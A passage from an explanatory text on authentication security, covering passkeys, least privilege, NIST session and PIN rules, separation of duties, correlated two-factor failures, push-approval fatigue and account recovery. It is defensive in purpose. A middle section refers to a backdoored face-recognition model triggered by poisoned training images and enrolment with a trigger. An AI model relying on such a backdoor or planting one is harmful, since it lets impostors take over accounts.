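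Many passkeys also synchronise across a user's devices through a cloud account. Carla therefore keeps her access if she loses her phone, but an attacker who gets into the cloud account may be able to copy the keys to his own device. NIST does not allow synchronised keys at the highest of its three assurance levels, where the private key must stay in protected hardware.

### Fewer rights and fresh proof

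Once the system has accepted Ben as Carla, the damage he can do depends on what her session is allowed to do. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the rights needed for the task. Carla might spend one hour a month creating accounts and the rest of her time looking at payslips. If her everyday account can only read payslips, and a separate administrator account opens only with a hardware key, a wrong face match lets Ben read payslips but not create accounts.

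Least privilege helps less against horizontal escalation. Ana's account already has only a clerk's rights, and those are the rights Ben wants. The company could still limit how many records one session can open in an hour, so that a wrong acceptance exposes only some of her department's records.

A system can also limit the damage by asking for fresh proof before a sensitive action, such as changing bank details, but asking for the same proof again achieves little. If Ben's disguise gets him in 97% of the time within five attempts, and the second check allows another five, he will get through both checks at least 94% of the time. The rate would be close to 97% if a disguise that worked once nearly always worked again.

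NIST requires a PIN that unlocks a key to have at least four digits and recommends six. It allows at most ten wrong guesses in a row. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit one. An attacker's chances are better against real users, since many of the people Tiefenau and colleagues surveyed had chosen an easy PIN.

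The guidelines also require the face check that releases a key to be separate from unlocking the phone. If Carla leaves her phone unlocked on a desk, Ben still has to pass that check to use her passkey. But both operations may use the same face, so someone who has fooled the lock screen can probably fool the second check.

Session timeouts limit how long a wrong acceptance lasts. At its middle assurance level, NIST recommends ending a session after 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. After the inactivity timeout, a password or a biometric alone can resume the session. At the highest level, the session must end within 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes of inactivity. Resuming it requires the full login. An access token issued to an app may remain valid long after the session ends, so the company must also cancel tokens when it discovers an intruder.

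Apple requires the passcode after 48 hours without an unlock. It also requires the passcode if nobody has entered it for six and a half days and nobody has unlocked the device with biometrics in the last four hours. Under these two rules, an impostor whom Face ID accepted at least every four hours would never reach a time limit. He would still need the passcode after a restart or a remote lock command from the owner.

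### Separating the people who train and the people who enrol

Le Roux and colleagues' most successful backdoor requires poisoned training images and someone who enrols wearing the trigger. If Ben can both add training images and enrol staff, he can enrol a fake employee wearing the trigger and assign that employee an administrator's role. If one team trains the model and another enrols staff and assigns roles, he needs an accomplice.

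This separation does not stop every backdoor. The purple-sunglasses attack required access only to the training set, because Carla was already an enrolled administrator. To prevent that attack, the company would need either a second person to approve changes to the training data or an administrator login that does not rely on the face model alone.

Support staff can also misuse their access to users' accounts. NIST's examples of insider threats include a customer support representative who colludes with an attacker. A company could let one employee start replacing Carla's phone and require another to approve it. This would not help if both employees logged in through the same backdoored face system, because Ben could then impersonate both of them.

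### When two factors fail together

Two factors multiply an attacker's difficulties only if he has to overcome them separately. Suppose he can defeat each one 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, he defeats both 0.01% of the time. If in another 0.5% of attacks he finds a single weakness that defeats both, his overall success rate rises to about 0.51%, roughly 50 times as high, and strengthening either factor alone would hardly lower it.

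A phone can create such a weakness. Carla's phone may hold her passkey, check her face and receive her text messages. Someone who steals it and has watched her enter the passcode may be able to use all three. In the UK's payment rules, the FCA's *Article 9 Independence of the elements* requires that a breach of one element of a login not compromise the reliability of the others, and requires extra safeguards when one multi-purpose device carries them.

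One leak can also defeat two biometrics. An attacker could use a video of Carla speaking to imitate both her face and her voice. This may soon matter for payments in the European Union. Current rules require two elements from different categories, such as something you know and something you are. The planned Payment Services Regulation would also accept two biometric elements, such as face and voice, according to IDnow, an identity-verification vendor with a commercial interest in the change. The European Banking Authority would then have 18 months to define in practice what makes two elements independent. If its definition requires only two separate algorithms, the same video could still defeat both checks.

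The regulation was not yet law in the summer of 2026. HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook* reports that negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and Ifrim (2026), writing on 30 July, described the texts as about to be adopted.

An attacker may also persuade the user to supply the second factor. Some services used to let users approve a login by tapping a request sent to their phone. Attackers who already had the password kept sending requests until the user approved one to stop the interruptions. NIST reports that this has happened in practice, and it no longer accepts the method. The user now has to transfer a code between the phone and the login page. This is evidence that a second factor can fail in use, but NIST doesn't say how many attacks occurred or compare account takeovers before and after the change.

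Account recovery can undo all of these protections. NIST calls it the weak point of many authentication mechanisms, because there are few ways to identify someone who has lost an authenticator and call centres are expensive. If the payroll service lets Carla reset her password and register a new phone using only her email, anyone who gets into her mailbox can take over her account.

At the middle assurance level, the guidelines require Carla to present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, present one code plus an authenticator she still has, or prove her identity again as she did at enrolment. If the service kept a good enough biometric sample or identity document from enrolment, it may repeat only the step that checks the claimant against it. If that step is a remote face check, an attacker using a rebuilt or animated version of Carla's face might pass it and register his own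 phone without ever touching hers. This would conflict with the guidelines' advice that nobody should be able to use one factor to obtain an authenticator of a different kind.

Services must also send a notification of every recovery to the addresses on the account, and they must support at least two addresses per account. Carla could then report the new phone, provided the attacker does not control all the addresses and she reads the message before he has used her rights. A waiting period before the new phone can create accounts or change bank details would give her more time.
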